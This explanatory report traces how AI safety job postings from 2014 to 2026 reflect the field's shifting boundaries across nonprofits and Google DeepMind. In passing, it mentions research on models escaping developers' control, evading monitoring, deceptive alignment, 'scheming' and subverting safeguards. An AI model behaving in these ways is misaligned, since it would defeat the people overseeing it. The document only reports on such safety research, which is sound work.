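# What Job Postings Show About the Changing Boundaries of AI Safety, 2014–2026

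## What a job posting can tell us about a field

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Nonprofits, universities, AI companies and governments employ people to do it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of AI safety and the neighbouring field of AI ethics to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to put AI systems to practical use. People still don't agree on what AI safety includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, that a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many researchers would probably accept this definition, but they argue that in practice people in the field often reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal. They distinguish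 the "manifest" concept of AI safety, which people believe they are using, from the "operative" concept, which determines how they apply the term. The operative concept matters because a discipline's borders influence who works together and which researchers politicians treat as experts.

Hiring texts are evidence of what organisations mean by "AI safety" in practice. An organisation can leave the term vague in a mission statement, but to fill a post it has to name the work, describe the person it wants and assign that person to a team. It does this in a job posting, which is a public notice of one role with a title, duties and requirements, or in a hiring announcement, which is longer, explains a team's work and invites applications, often for several roles. Most of these texts are dated, so a reader can compare one from 2014 with one from 2026.

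Researchers in other fields have used job postings as evidence for some time. *The collection and analysis of job advertisements* reviewed 70 such studies in library and information science alone, many of which tracked changes in skills. Postings can also show that claims about a trend are exaggerated. When commentators were predicting a new profession of "prompt engineer", *Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025) collected 20,662 LinkedIn postings for that role and four established data and AI roles, and only 72 were for prompt engineers.

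### Boundary work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists publicly separate science from other activities when authority, careers and money depend on it, whereas philosophers had long looked for the feature that makes science unique. He called this practice boundary work, which means attributing selected characteristics to science so that some other activity falls outside it. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, campaigning for public support, presented science as empirical and useful when the rival was religion, and as abstract theory when the rival was engineering. Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is both of those things and Tyndall chose which to emphasize according to the rival. Gieryn expected boundary work wherever a profession tries to expand into others' territory,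 exclude rivals in its own ranks or protect its autonomy, and thought that specialties within a science would use it against each other too. An academic appointment can also prompt boundary work, and Gieryn's later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, has a chapter on the 1836 competition for a chair of logic and metaphysics at Edinburgh.

Most employers are less combative than Tyndall when they write job postings. One who advertises a role on biological weapons under the heading "AI safety" is probably just trying to fill it. But that employer is still classing weapons expertise as part of the field and paying for it. Enough such decisions could change the field's boundaries without anyone arguing for the change.

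### Four parts of a posting

Four parts of a job posting help show where a field's boundary lies: the title and team, the problem the employer describes, the required skills, and the role's place in the organisation. One part alone is not enough. For example, a company that wants to stop its chatbot from helping anyone make a nerve agent could hire a machine-learning researcher to train the model to refuse, a chemist to write test questions, or an investigator to find the accounts behind repeated requests. The three postings would describe the same problem but differ in almost everything else.

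The title and team show what the employer calls the work. Two technical titles recur across the industry. Employers judge research scientists more on original research and research engineers more on building and running experiments. Titles are poor evidence of a job's tasks, however. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classified US postings by their duties as well as their titles. It found that 94% of postings for machine learning engineers involved building AI systems, but only 52% of those for data scientists did. According to Work Shift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs*, software that assigns occupations from job titles alone picks the right detailed category only 30% to 49% of the time.

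The stated problem is the passage, often near the top, where the employer explains what could go wrong and what the new hire will do about it. It shows whether the employer is worried about a system with aims of its own, a criminal using a chatbot, or an unfair loan decision.

Employers are probably most candid about the skills they require, since asking for the wrong skills brings the wrong applicants, but they can give little detail. Work Shift cites an analysis in which a typical advertisement ran to about 1,000 words, fewer than 200 of them arguably about skills. The Atlanta Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, uses postings with the caveat that they signal demand for a skill only to the extent that firms are explicit about what the job involves.

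A role's place in the organisation means whom the new person reports to and which teams they work alongside, such as research, product, legal or security. It can show a concern spreading into existing jobs. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) examined 1,143 US postings for privacy work and found AI-related language in 51% of them. This language appeared across compliance, legal and governance roles rather than forming a separate occupation. A search for only the title "AI governance manager" would have missed most of it.

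### The concerns whose borders are in question

**Alignment** means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 assessment by a large group of researchers, has a wider definition that includes human "intentions, values, or norms", which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice between those groups is disputed, as the entry on ethics below explains.

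**Misuse** is harm that people deliberately do with an AI system, as opposed to harm that comes from the system's own aims. Alignment does not remove it and can make it worse, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants will also serve a user who wants a weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards (filters, monitoring, usage rules and enforcement) to stop misuse of released models. Whether this work counts as AI safety depends on the definition. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which set much of the field's early technical agenda, was about "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote it, which excludes deliberate misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Two definitions are not enough to establish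 a trend, but if the field's focus did shift in those ten years, job postings are a natural place to look for evidence of it.

**AI ethics** is work on fairness, privacy, bias, accountability and other social effects of AI. *Studying People to Study AI* adds transparency and sustainability to the list, and describes the field as distinctive because it starts from the experience of the communities that AI systems affect. AI ethics differs from AI safety partly in how it explains failures. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social systems that encode old inequities and then spread them at scale. Ethics researchers therefore ask whose interests the objective represents. Critics of AI safety say that speculative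 catastrophes draw money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, while critics of AI ethics say that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate the two camps are, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of co-author links joined people in the same category, so the division is real. The categories are based on lists of keywords, however, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both lists, which means many work in both camps.

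**AI governance** covers the laws, policies and organisational rules that direct how AI is built and used. In job postings, the phrase can refer to two quite different jobs. One involves drafting proposals for regulating the most powerful models, a subject that Harding and Kirk-Giannini count as a growing part of AI safety. The other involves checking, for example, that a bank's software complies with privacy law. The job title is often ambiguous, but the duties usually make clear which one the employer means.

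**Information security** means protecting computers, data and model files from theft or attack. It is a much older profession than AI safety, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a system's security separately from its safety. In practice, protecting model files matters to both fields, because anyone who steals one can run the model without the filters or monitoring its owner uses to prevent misuse.

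The labels also change. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper on social workers' roles in technology, describes successive waves of names, from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety, and treats the changes as a sign that these communities have not yet settled into disciplines. If that is right, some apparent changes in hiring will be changes in vocabulary. A new team name is weak evidence of new work if the duties and skills stay the same.

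### The limits of postings as evidence

Job postings don't always lead to hires. Work Shift notes that some firms advertise to collect CVs when they have no job to fill, and others advertise after they have already chosen a candidate. It reports no known analysis of how often advertisements lead to successful hires. Postings may especially underrepresent senior people. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita found that managerial roles made up a larger part of the estimated AI development workforce than the postings had suggested.

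Postings do not correspond one-to-one with jobs. One notice for "research engineers" may lead to five hires, while a single vacancy may appear on several sites. Lightcast, whose data many labour economists use, discards up to 80% of the advertisements it collects because they are duplicates, according to its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*. The definition of the field matters at least as much. From the same 485 million US postings, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita counted 1.6 million AI jobs under their narrow definition and 80 million under an older one based on occupation. The counts differ this much even though AI is a more clearly defined category than AI safety.

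Some postings are expressions of interest, which collect names for possible future roles without promising a vacancy. These would not count in the official US survey of job openings. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2013) reports that the survey requires a specific position, work that could start within 30 days and an active search for outside candidates. An expression of interest can still indicate what an employer expects to need, but it is poor evidence that the employer has the budget for it.

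Many jobs are never advertised publicly, though it is hard to say how many. Davis and colleagues found that 42% of US hires took place at establishments that had reported no vacancy at the end of the previous month. That figure does not measure advertising, because the survey counts word-of-mouth recruiting as an active search, and some of the jobs opened and were filled within the month, perhaps with an advertisement. Work Shift therefore seems to go too far in reading a similar figure as a sign that hiring depends heavily on channels other than postings. The Atlanta Fed cites estimates that 60% to 70% of vacancies appear online, with good coverage of high-skill jobs. Most AI safety jobs are high-skill, but these estimates are averages for a whole economy. Hiring may work differently in a small field where people know each other, and only the field's employers can report how they fill their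 jobs.

Old job postings survive unevenly. *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, found that 38% of webpages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. Most of the lost pages had disappeared from websites that otherwise still worked, according to the summary quoted in *New Report From Pew Research* (Price, 2024). The same thing happens when an employer fills a job and takes the posting down. The record of AI safety postings is therefore likely to be thinnest in the early years, and failing to find a posting from 2015 is only weak evidence that it never existed.

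Finally, employers write postings to attract applicants and to satisfy their lawyers and personnel departments. A prominent AI company also knows that journalists and regulators may read them. As in Tyndall's case, a description can be true and still show the side that suits the audience. A paragraph about protecting humanity is good evidence of how a company wants a team to look, but weaker evidence of what the team does day to day.

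These problems affect some uses of postings more than others. A 2014 comparison by Georgetown's Center on Education and the Workforce, described by Work Shift, found that online advertisements and official counts of job openings rose and fell together, so postings are more reliable for tracking trends than for estimating totals. Changes within one employer's postings are probably more reliable still, because the organisation tends to write and recruit in the same way, at least until it changes its recruiters.

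Job postings can help answer three questions about the years from 2014 to 2026. The first is how the skills, team names and stated goals in AI safety hiring changed. The second is which of the five concerns came to share a team or a job description, and which separated. The third and hardest is how far hiring reveals research priorities, since an organisation may advertise most for the work it finds difficult to staff and give the work it values most to people it already has.

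## Nonprofit and university postings: from mathematics to policy

Many of the surviving postings from the early years come from two small employers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom until it closed in 2024. Both worried about future AI systems more capable than people and hired a few researchers at a time.

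### One Oxford job becomes three

In January 2012 FHI advertised a single three-year research fellowship on the long-term future of machine intelligence, covering impacts, risks, technical developments and foundational issues. The salary was £29,099 to £39,107 a year. The notice survives because ISPR, an academic news site, copied it in *Job* (2012). It suggested a background in computer science, mathematics or philosophy but did not require any of them.

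MIRI's needs were narrower. In a February 2014 notice, it was looking for mathematicians to work on "Friendly AI theory", its name for designing a very capable AI whose goals are good for people. It told them to apply to a research workshop instead of applying for the job, presumably so that it could see them work on its problems first. MIRI took ordinary applications for a grants manager, a science writer and an executive assistant. A count of the vacancies in the notice would therefore include three support jobs but no clear number of research posts, even though MIRI existed to do research.

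FHI's next surviving advertisement, from April 2015, has "Artificial Intelligence Safety" in the job title. Daniel Dewey, who worked there, sent it to a mailing list. According to Dewey (2015), in *Research position on AI at Future of Humanity Institute*, the fellow would earn £30,434 to £37,394 and spend two years on the long-term safety of machine intelligence, including "technical issues in AI control". FHI required a bachelor's degree in mathematics, computer science, statistics or a similar subject. A PhD and expertise in machine learning were desirable but not required. In 2015 it was far from obvious which methods would produce the future machines FHI was worried about, so making machine learning expertise optional was less odd than it looks now.

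Eight months later, FHI divided the subject among separate posts. *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) listed four postdoctoral posts, three of them in a new Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre.

| Post | Work | Background sought |
|---|---|---|
| AI (technical safety) | Improve on proposed solutions to the "control problem", which is how to keep a system more capable than its makers under control | Computer science, mathematics or statistics; knowledge of current machine learning research |
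| AI policy | Assess the social, economic and strategic effects of future technologies and analyse policy responses | Economics, political science, social science or risk analysis |
| AI strategy | Judge which technologies that nobody has built yet are plausible and could affect AI development, and what would follow | Left open; a mix of science, technology or philosophy, with strong analytical ability |
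| Decisions about catastrophic threats | Develop ways to make decisions under deep uncertainty about risks to humanity's survival | A generalist able to combine philosophy with mathematics or economics |

The fourth post was for a separate project funded by the European Research Council, in which AI was one possible case alongside nuclear weapons, climate and biotechnology. The other three show that technical and policy work on AI were already distinct jobs at the end of 2015, with different duties and almost no overlap in the degrees FHI suggested. Knowledge of machine learning had also become part of the technical job. FHI still encouraged strong mathematicians and machine learning researchers with no safety experience to apply, as long as they were willing to switch to safety work.

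Funding probably contributed to the split. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds and promotes work on risks from AI, had recommended a $1.5 million grant for the centre. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) describes the proposal as a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre to develop policies that governments and industry could adopt. The institute listed the proposal under "AI Safety Research", so at least one important donor already counted policy as part of the field. FHI put a technical researcher into a centre whose stated purpose was policy.

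These distinctions involved few people. In *AI strategy and policy research positions at FHI (deadline Jan 6)*, the mathematician Andrew Critch urged readers to apply for the centre's three new posts and counted twelve people in the world doing full-time research on existential risk from AI (the risk that AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). If he was right, filling the posts with newcomers would have enlarged the field by a quarter. Critch also hoped for applicants with technical training who were willing to think well outside their formal qualifications, which suggests that the work was divided less strictly in practice than in the advertisement.

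By 2019 the division had produced separate research groups. In that year's hiring round, the Future of Humanity Institute sought technical researchers to contribute to "safe, robust AGI systems that are aligned with human values" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). Its Center for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the 2015 centre, sought people from international relations, law, history, economics and several other disciplines, and described machine learning expertise as useful but not required. The governance group had already published work on malicious uses of AI. The institute listed the ethics of current AI systems separately, among the areas where it hoped to build capacity. It was therefore interested in alignment, misuse and ethics, but placed them in different parts of the organisation.

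The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge was also recruiting for policy work. An undated notice sought applicants for a postdoctoral post from public policy, law, economics, computer science and the social study of science.

### From proofs to programs at MIRI

MIRI kept hiring for mathematics while Oxford diversified its hiring. In March 2016, MIRI's *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* advertised for a researcher to build theorem provers that can reason about themselves. A theorem prover is a program that constructs or checks formal proofs, and MIRI wanted one that could prove facts about software containing a very similar prover.

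This matters for AI safety because a highly capable system might have to decide whether to trust another system that reasons as it does, such as a successor it has designed. A result in logic called Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the obvious policy of accepting anything the other system can prove. By this theorem, if a formal system strong enough to express arithmetic can prove "if P is provable here, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every P would therefore prove every statement, including false ones, so no consistent system of this kind can give blanket approval to the proofs of a system with the same axioms. MIRI accepted that there were "Gödelian reasons" (after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved the best-known limits of this kind) to doubt that self-referential reasoning could work in full generality. It replied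 that many tasks with no fully general solution have good partial ones, and that people manage to trust their own reasoning in many contexts.

The project would begin with a smaller step, implementing a strongly typed programming language inside itself. In a typed language, every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "list", which restricts what a program can do with it. Some languages have dependent types, which can mention particular values, so "a list of exactly n items" can be a type. These types can state theorems. A program of the right type is then a proof of the theorem, and the computer checks the proof by checking the program's type. Agda, Coq and Lean work this way. MIRI asked for experience in functional programming, a style that builds programs out of mathematical functions, and preferred applicants who knew a language with dependent types. It thought existing attempts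 fell short because one used too weak a logic and another did not let the language represent itself. The work would probably take several years, though MIRI admitted it could not predict how hard it would be.

The 2016 posting does not require machine learning. MIRI now called its specialism "long-term AI safety and robustness work" instead of Friendly AI theory, but the skills it sought had changed less, from mathematics in general to a branch of logic close to programming. The page stayed online long after the search had ended. In 2022 MIRI added a note that it was not actively trying to fill the role, so for some time before that, anyone collecting postings could have counted a vacancy that had probably lapsed.

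By November 2018 MIRI wanted programmers. Nate Soares, writing for the institute, explained that it had previously known how to speed up its research only by adding an unusual kind of mathematician. Its new projects involved building software to test ideas about alignment, so good engineers could now contribute directly. Much of the code was in Haskell, another functional language, and the researchers often thought about it in terms of type theory, so the new jobs seem to have grown out of the 2016 one. Applicants had to be very strong programmers but did not need a PhD, a machine learning background or any research experience. MIRI still recruited through workshops, including a four-and-a-half-day course on AI risk for computer scientists.

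MIRI was recruiting programmers for a different approach from the rest of the AI industry's. One of its aims was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Soares thought that a very capable system built on principles like those of 2018 would be too opaque to align, even after major improvements in its robustness. Later postings often mention programming and machine learning together, but MIRI wanted programmers for work that departed from standard machine learning.

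Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a reason to release them, partly for fear that insights about alignment might help others build more powerful AI. He expected this to make researchers harder to attract and evaluate. The institute was also recruiting for projects whose technical details it would not publish, which limits how much readers can learn about the research from the text. He said MIRI was not trying to influence the wider field, because most people motivated by AI safety were already doing that. He sent readers interested in "social/coordination problems" to FHI's governance programme, and named three other dedicated technical teams, at the University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

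### Language models create other kinds of job

The nonprofits that began hiring in the early 2020s could work on language models that AI companies had already built. In October 2021 Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit with ten staff, was recruiting researchers and engineers for "applied" alignment research, which meant trying to make ideas for aligning AI work in practice. Its project at the time was to modify a language model so that the model would never continue a story by describing someone getting injured. Redwood expected to have difficulty finding people who could lead machine learning projects, carry them out and judge which alignment problems were worth attacking. It guessed that about 100 people worldwide worked on alignment because of existential risk: some 30 each in specialist organisations, companies and universities, 10 working independently, and none in government. This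 figure is rougher than Critch's twelve and covers a slightly different group, but the number of people in the field probably grew several-fold in six years.

In November 2021, *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles* (Jack R and billzito, 2021) again described the work as applied alignment. Redwood ranked its openings by how much it wanted more applications. A generalist to help run the organisation and its shared office space ranked first, ahead of research and engineering staff, though that order may simply reflect a shortage of suitable applicants.

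Theory continued alongside the applied work. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also in Berkeley, had two researchers and hoped to add one or two more. *ARC is hiring!* described a search for alignment methods that would keep working regardless of how large machine learning models became or what went on inside them. The main problem was "eliciting latent knowledge", or training a model to report honestly what it believes. ARC's researchers worked by proposing an algorithm and then looking for a case in which it would fail. They wanted creative people with experience designing algorithms, proving theorems or making vague concepts precise, but did not require a research background. The salary was $150,000 to $400,000, and interns would earn $15,000 a month.

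ARC's next hiring round suggests that AI safety did not simply move away from mathematics. In 2023, according to *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, its theory team needed people trained in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science more than before. The research had run into concrete mathematical problems, and applicants would take a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles. The pay range was the same as in the previous round. The team paused hiring in January 2024.

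Meanwhile, a second group inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was hiring for quite different work. Its project, new in mid-2022, was on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The team set up language models to act over many steps and tested whether they could carry out tasks that would help a system gain power or escape its developers' control. It hoped that companies would make commitments based on the results. For example, a company might agree that once a certain capability appeared, it would not train a larger model until it had met a standard for alignment. The jobs were technical, but this goal involved governance from the start.

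ARC advertised for a researcher and a software engineer. The researcher needed a good understanding of language models and alignment risk, along with basic coding ability. The engineer needed strong coding skills, and thinking about alignment was nice to have. ARC Evals, the evaluations project that later became a separate organisation called METR, reused much of the engineering notice in *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*. In the new version, "a lot of uncertainty" about whether the team was on the right track became "some uncertainty", and the team expected to change direction "sometimes" rather than "a lot". ARC Evals also added a list of achievements, including evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

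The other two newcomers hired engineers for their own reasons. The Fund for Alignment Research, now FAR.AI, started in 2022 because its founders saw that some academics and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no way to hire them. It offered research engineers contracts of six to twelve months at $50 to $100 an hour, initially to help with the founders' own projects. Apollo Research, based in London, was recruiting in summer 2023 and said it had enough ideas but needed more people to carry them out. It planned to hire one to three people in interpretability (research on what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) and two to four in evaluations. It was concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Apollo intended to combine evidence from interpretability and evaluations when it audited companies'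 models, and it already had a small policy team to help build a system of AI auditing.

### The same nonprofits in 2025 and 2026

METR's later postings put more weight on reliable engineering. In about 2024 METR offered a research scientist $158,000 to $365,000 and required a major role in at least one machine learning project. In March 2026 it merged its applications for scientists, engineers and research leads under one title, "Member of Technical Staff", at about $286,000 to $503,000 (METR, 2026). It was hiring mainly for its evaluations team, which it said depended much more on execution and software engineering than on research science. An infrastructure engineer needed eight years' experience with cloud systems, while familiarity with "the wacky world of AI safety" was optional.

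A more detailed posting from about August 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, helps explain the change. It required software engineering, speed and attention to detail, and listed research judgement as optional. METR wanted its evaluations to be able to play a formal part in regulation, but conceded that they were not yet consistent, large or fast enough. New staff would coordinate with regulators and AI companies and write up results for different audiences. Here a policy goal increased the demand for engineers, which a comparison of "technical" and "policy" job titles would not show.

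METR's demand for security skills also changed. In 2022, cybersecurity knowledge was a bonus for a researcher because it helped in judging how well a model performed dangerous tasks. By about August 2026, METR was hiring a dedicated engineer to secure its own software (*Platform Engineer, Application Security*) for $328,000 to $579,000, more than it advertised for running evaluations. METR explained that its work depended on the trust of AI companies, governments and the public. The higher pay does not show that METR considered security more important than evaluation, since METR has to compete with what other employers offer the same people.

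The stated goal changed less than the skills. In 2022 the team wanted to know how close models were to being able to take power. METR's later, undated *Careers* page describes methods for tracking "AI risk from loss of control". The work now includes publishing full risk assessments and studying models' ability to evade monitoring.

Apollo Research's postings came to cover fewer research topics but more kinds of jobs. In its posting *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, from about October 2025, Apollo said it was not hiring for interpretability, which had been half of its original technical plan. The posting alone does not show whether Apollo had abandoned interpretability or simply had enough people for it. The main subject was now "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, and applicants could be self-taught. Apollo had begun with two research teams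 and a small policy group, but by the end of the year it also wanted software engineers, its first full-time lawyer, and a specialist in Washington to manage relations with US intelligence agencies.

FAR.AI grew from a service for other researchers into an institute with its own agenda. *Head of Engineering (Research)* (2026) described a job overseeing an expansion from 15 to 30 technical staff and managing relationships with AI companies and government safety institutes. *Research Lead* (2026) called publications useful but defined success as changing what AI companies and governments did, a standard that would be unusual in a university. The research lead would still write code and run experiments. Like METR, FAR.AI now used one title for scientists and engineers, and *Research Scientist* acknowledged that the two roles overlapped considerably.

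The skills Redwood Research required changed least. In its 2026 posting, *Member of Technical Staff*, Redwood asked for machine learning and software engineering, much as it had in its 2021 notices. Its goal had broadened from applied alignment to the safe development of AI, and it now listed "strategic advising" beside technical research. One example of its work was "AI control", which at Redwood means keeping an AI system safe to use even if it is deliberately trying to subvert the safeguards. FHI had used nearly the same words in 2015 for the much broader problem of controlling a superhuman system, so a keyword search for "control" would mix two different research programmes.

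### MIRI turns to governance

MIRI changed the most of any of these employers. In its September 2025 posting for a *Technical Governance Researcher*, MIRI said it had historically been very focused on technical alignment research and had shifted towards communication and AI governance since summer 2023. The new researcher would study how AI could cause large-scale harm, respond to government consultations, brief policymakers, criticise companies' safety policies and design better ones. The work might also involve testing models or benchmarking computer hardware. The salary was $120,000 to $200,000.

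MIRI did not require a degree, but it especially wanted people with experience in AI policy, broad knowledge of AI safety research, or knowledge of "compute governance", which means regulating AI through the specialised chips needed to build it. It also expected applicants to broadly share its goals, including the view that the world needs an "Off Switch" for AI. The institute now needed someone who could explain a technical problem to officials, whereas in 2016 it had needed someone who could make a programming language describe itself.

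Other MIRI notices confirm that this was a change of direction, not a single experimental hire. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) offered an eight-week governance fellowship at $1,200 a week. When recruiting for its 2026 communications team, MIRI said it wanted to put its worldview in front of "as many eyes as possible". Seven years earlier, Soares had told applicants that MIRI's research was not a form of outreach. By August 2026, MIRI was advertising for a policy adviser and wanted its governance team to produce research and get it implemented.

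These texts are good evidence of what MIRI decided, because the institute described the change itself and then hired accordingly. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the field. MIRI had always left some work to others, and several technical teams already existed elsewhere in 2018, so research that MIRI abandoned could have continued at other organisations.

### The choice of employers

The shift from mathematics to policy depends a good deal on beginning and ending with MIRI. Someone who began with FHI would find a policy post in 2015, before MIRI advertised for type theorists, and someone who stopped at ARC in 2023 would conclude that mathematics was becoming more important. Much of the apparent change also comes from new employers joining the series. METR, which sought cloud engineers, was a different organisation from MIRI and did different work. Only comparisons within one employer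 can show whether its hiring priorities changed.

The numbers are also small. ARC wanted one or two people in early 2022, and Apollo planned three to seven technical hires in 2023. One founder's decision could completely change such a record, and eight employers of this size can't be used to estimate what share of all AI safety jobs involved policy or engineering. The job-board counts later in this report address that question. An open posting also doesn't always mean a new vacancy. Job sites still listed MIRI's *Technical Governance Researcher* in June 2026, nine months after its original date, which could mean one unfilled job or continuous recruitment. METR's general expression of interest dates from January 2023 and was still open in 2026, but METR described it as a roster that it reviewed only occasionally.

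The series includes these employers because they, or people close to them, already called their work AI safety or alignment. Nearly all are in Berkeley, London or Oxford, and several had close ties. ARC's founder, for example, sat on Redwood's board, and the two organisations shared an office. Groups that studied biased hiring software or facial recognition were recruiting during the same years under other names, so the series leaves them out. The postings can therefore show policy and engineering entering organisations that already identified with AI safety, but not whether AI ethics was moving closer to the field or further away.

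## Google DeepMind: one safety team's announcements in 2022, 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind started in London in 2010 as DeepMind, and Google has owned it since 2014. The same safety team there published hiring announcements in May 2022, February 2025 and July 2026, which allows a closer comparison. Rohin Shah, who now leads the team, wrote or co-wrote all three. Some sentences reappear almost unchanged from one announcement to the next, which makes the differences easier to see.

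| | May 2022 | February 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team name | Alignment; Scalable Alignment | AGI Safety and Alignment Team | AGI Safety and Alignment Team |
| Stated goal | Stop AI systems from knowingly acting against their designers' wishes; make very capable systems do what people want, even when people find that hard to judge | Technical approaches to "severe harms" from AI | Reduce existential risks from AI |
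| Research topics | Theories of how alignment could fail, small experiments, interpretability; ways to help people supervise language models | AGI Alignment (oversight, interpretability); Frontier Safety (tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards) | Aligning Google's current models, stress testing, interpretability, control of AI agents, oversight |
| Roles | Research scientist (machine learning or cognitive science), research engineer, software engineer | Research scientist, research engineer, with engineers first | "Member of technical staff", leaning towards research or engineering |
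| Skills | Machine learning research or engineering; for some posts, experiments on people or work on large codebases, with no machine learning experience | Research skill, or strong software engineering with some machine learning | Engineering with coding agents, initiative, teamwork, shared beliefs about the risks of AGI |

### Two teams in 2022

*DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, 2022) describes the work of both teams. The Alignment Team was to develop approaches to alignment, and the Scalable Alignment Team was to make the best ones work on the strongest models. The Alignment Team ran many small projects, and each needed an explanation of how it would reduce existential risk. Beyond that, researchers could work on almost anything if they convinced their manager and found enough collaborators. The Scalable Alignment Team had fewer, larger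 projects, mostly on language models.

Scalable Alignment was worried about the people who supervise AI as well as the AI itself. Developers train a language model partly on human judgements of its answers, so mistakes in those judgements can affect what the model learns. A rater may miss a subtle factual error or reward an answer because it confirms a prejudice. One proposed remedy was debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which has won. The hope is that each system will expose flaws in the other's argument, so the person can judge a question that would otherwise be too hard.

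Whether debate works depends partly on how people respond to arguments, and DeepMind wanted to hire cognitive scientists to study this. The scientists would design and lead experiments on people, or the human part of experiments that also involved AI. Applicants needed a record of cognitive science research but did not need machine learning experience. Geoffrey Irving, Shah's co-author, had already argued for such hires in the 2019 paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*.

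The software engineers didn't need machine learning experience either, but they did need experience writing fast code and working in large shared codebases. According to the announcement, research engineer candidates for the Alignment Team and its sister team were probably worth interviewing if they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared the teams' interests.

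Scalable Alignment was also open to people mainly concerned about harm that language models were already doing. In its announcement, the team mentioned a 2021 DeepMind paper on ethical and social risks and welcomed machine learning researchers motivated by such harms, provided they were excited about removing them "even in subtle cases which humans have difficulty detecting". The formal posting, DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, likewise described language models as possible causes of "both near-term and long-term harms".

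### One team for severe harms in 2025

By August 2024 the two teams had become one, with 30 to 50 people depending on who was counted. In February 2025 Shah described it as Google DeepMind's primary team for technical work on severe harms. Its AGI Alignment side continued much of the earlier research, including debate and interpretability. Its Frontier Safety side developed and carried out the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for deciding when a model is dangerously capable and what protections it needs.

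Frontier Safety brought misuse into the team's work. In 2022 both teams had defined their problem by what an AI system might do wrong, without mentioning malicious users. The team's aims for the year now included sketching a "safety case" for misuse (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the protections are good enough) and a similar argument about deceptive alignment. One team was now working on both alignment and malicious use, which had belonged to separate groups at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2019.

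The team's first hires of 2025 would mostly be engineers, and one reader worried that safety research was becoming an afterthought. Shah replied that the round was small compared with the whole team and was "just correcting a minor imbalance", and expected to return to hiring a mixture of scientists and engineers around the middle of the year. Few employers explain a pattern in their postings this directly. An outsider could not have worked out from the vacancies that the reason was the mix of people already on the team.

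The part of the announcement where Shah explained how he chose research is better evidence of priorities. He thought a lot of simple or obvious work could make AI significantly safer if someone saw in time that it was needed and did it well. He called these projects "roofshots", in contrast to breakthroughs, or "moonshots". He included the team's work on debate, so the category was broader than routine testing.

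Shah used to think the team should do whatever seemed most important, but by 2025 he favoured projects that Google would eventually build into its own practice, or that needed a large AI company's computing power, models or confidential knowledge. He was more likely to suggest outside collaboration or mentoring for other projects. Over the previous year, about ten team members had supervised around 50 external researchers. Google DeepMind therefore never advertised jobs for some of the research the team wanted.

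Shah also used the text to persuade, answering the charge of "safety washing" (funding safety research for appearances) and comparing the company's output of safety papers with its rivals'. Ordinary postings rarely contain so much argument, but applicants had evidently been raising these doubts.

### Applied Interpretability

In the same round, the team advertised a job in a new group called Applied Interpretability. The group would start with two people, the new hire and the researcher Arthur Conmy, and would use information from inside models to make Google's products safer. The new hire would spend about half their time on original research and half on putting existing methods into practice.

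One such method is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether something is wrong, such as a user getting help with a cyberattack. A probe can be cheaper than having another model read every conversation. But Google's systems are so optimised for speed that getting access to this internal activity in a working product is an engineering problem. Conmy had already solved part of it while working on protections against ordinary policy violations. The team considered those violations lower-stakes but valued the project because later safety work could reuse the software.

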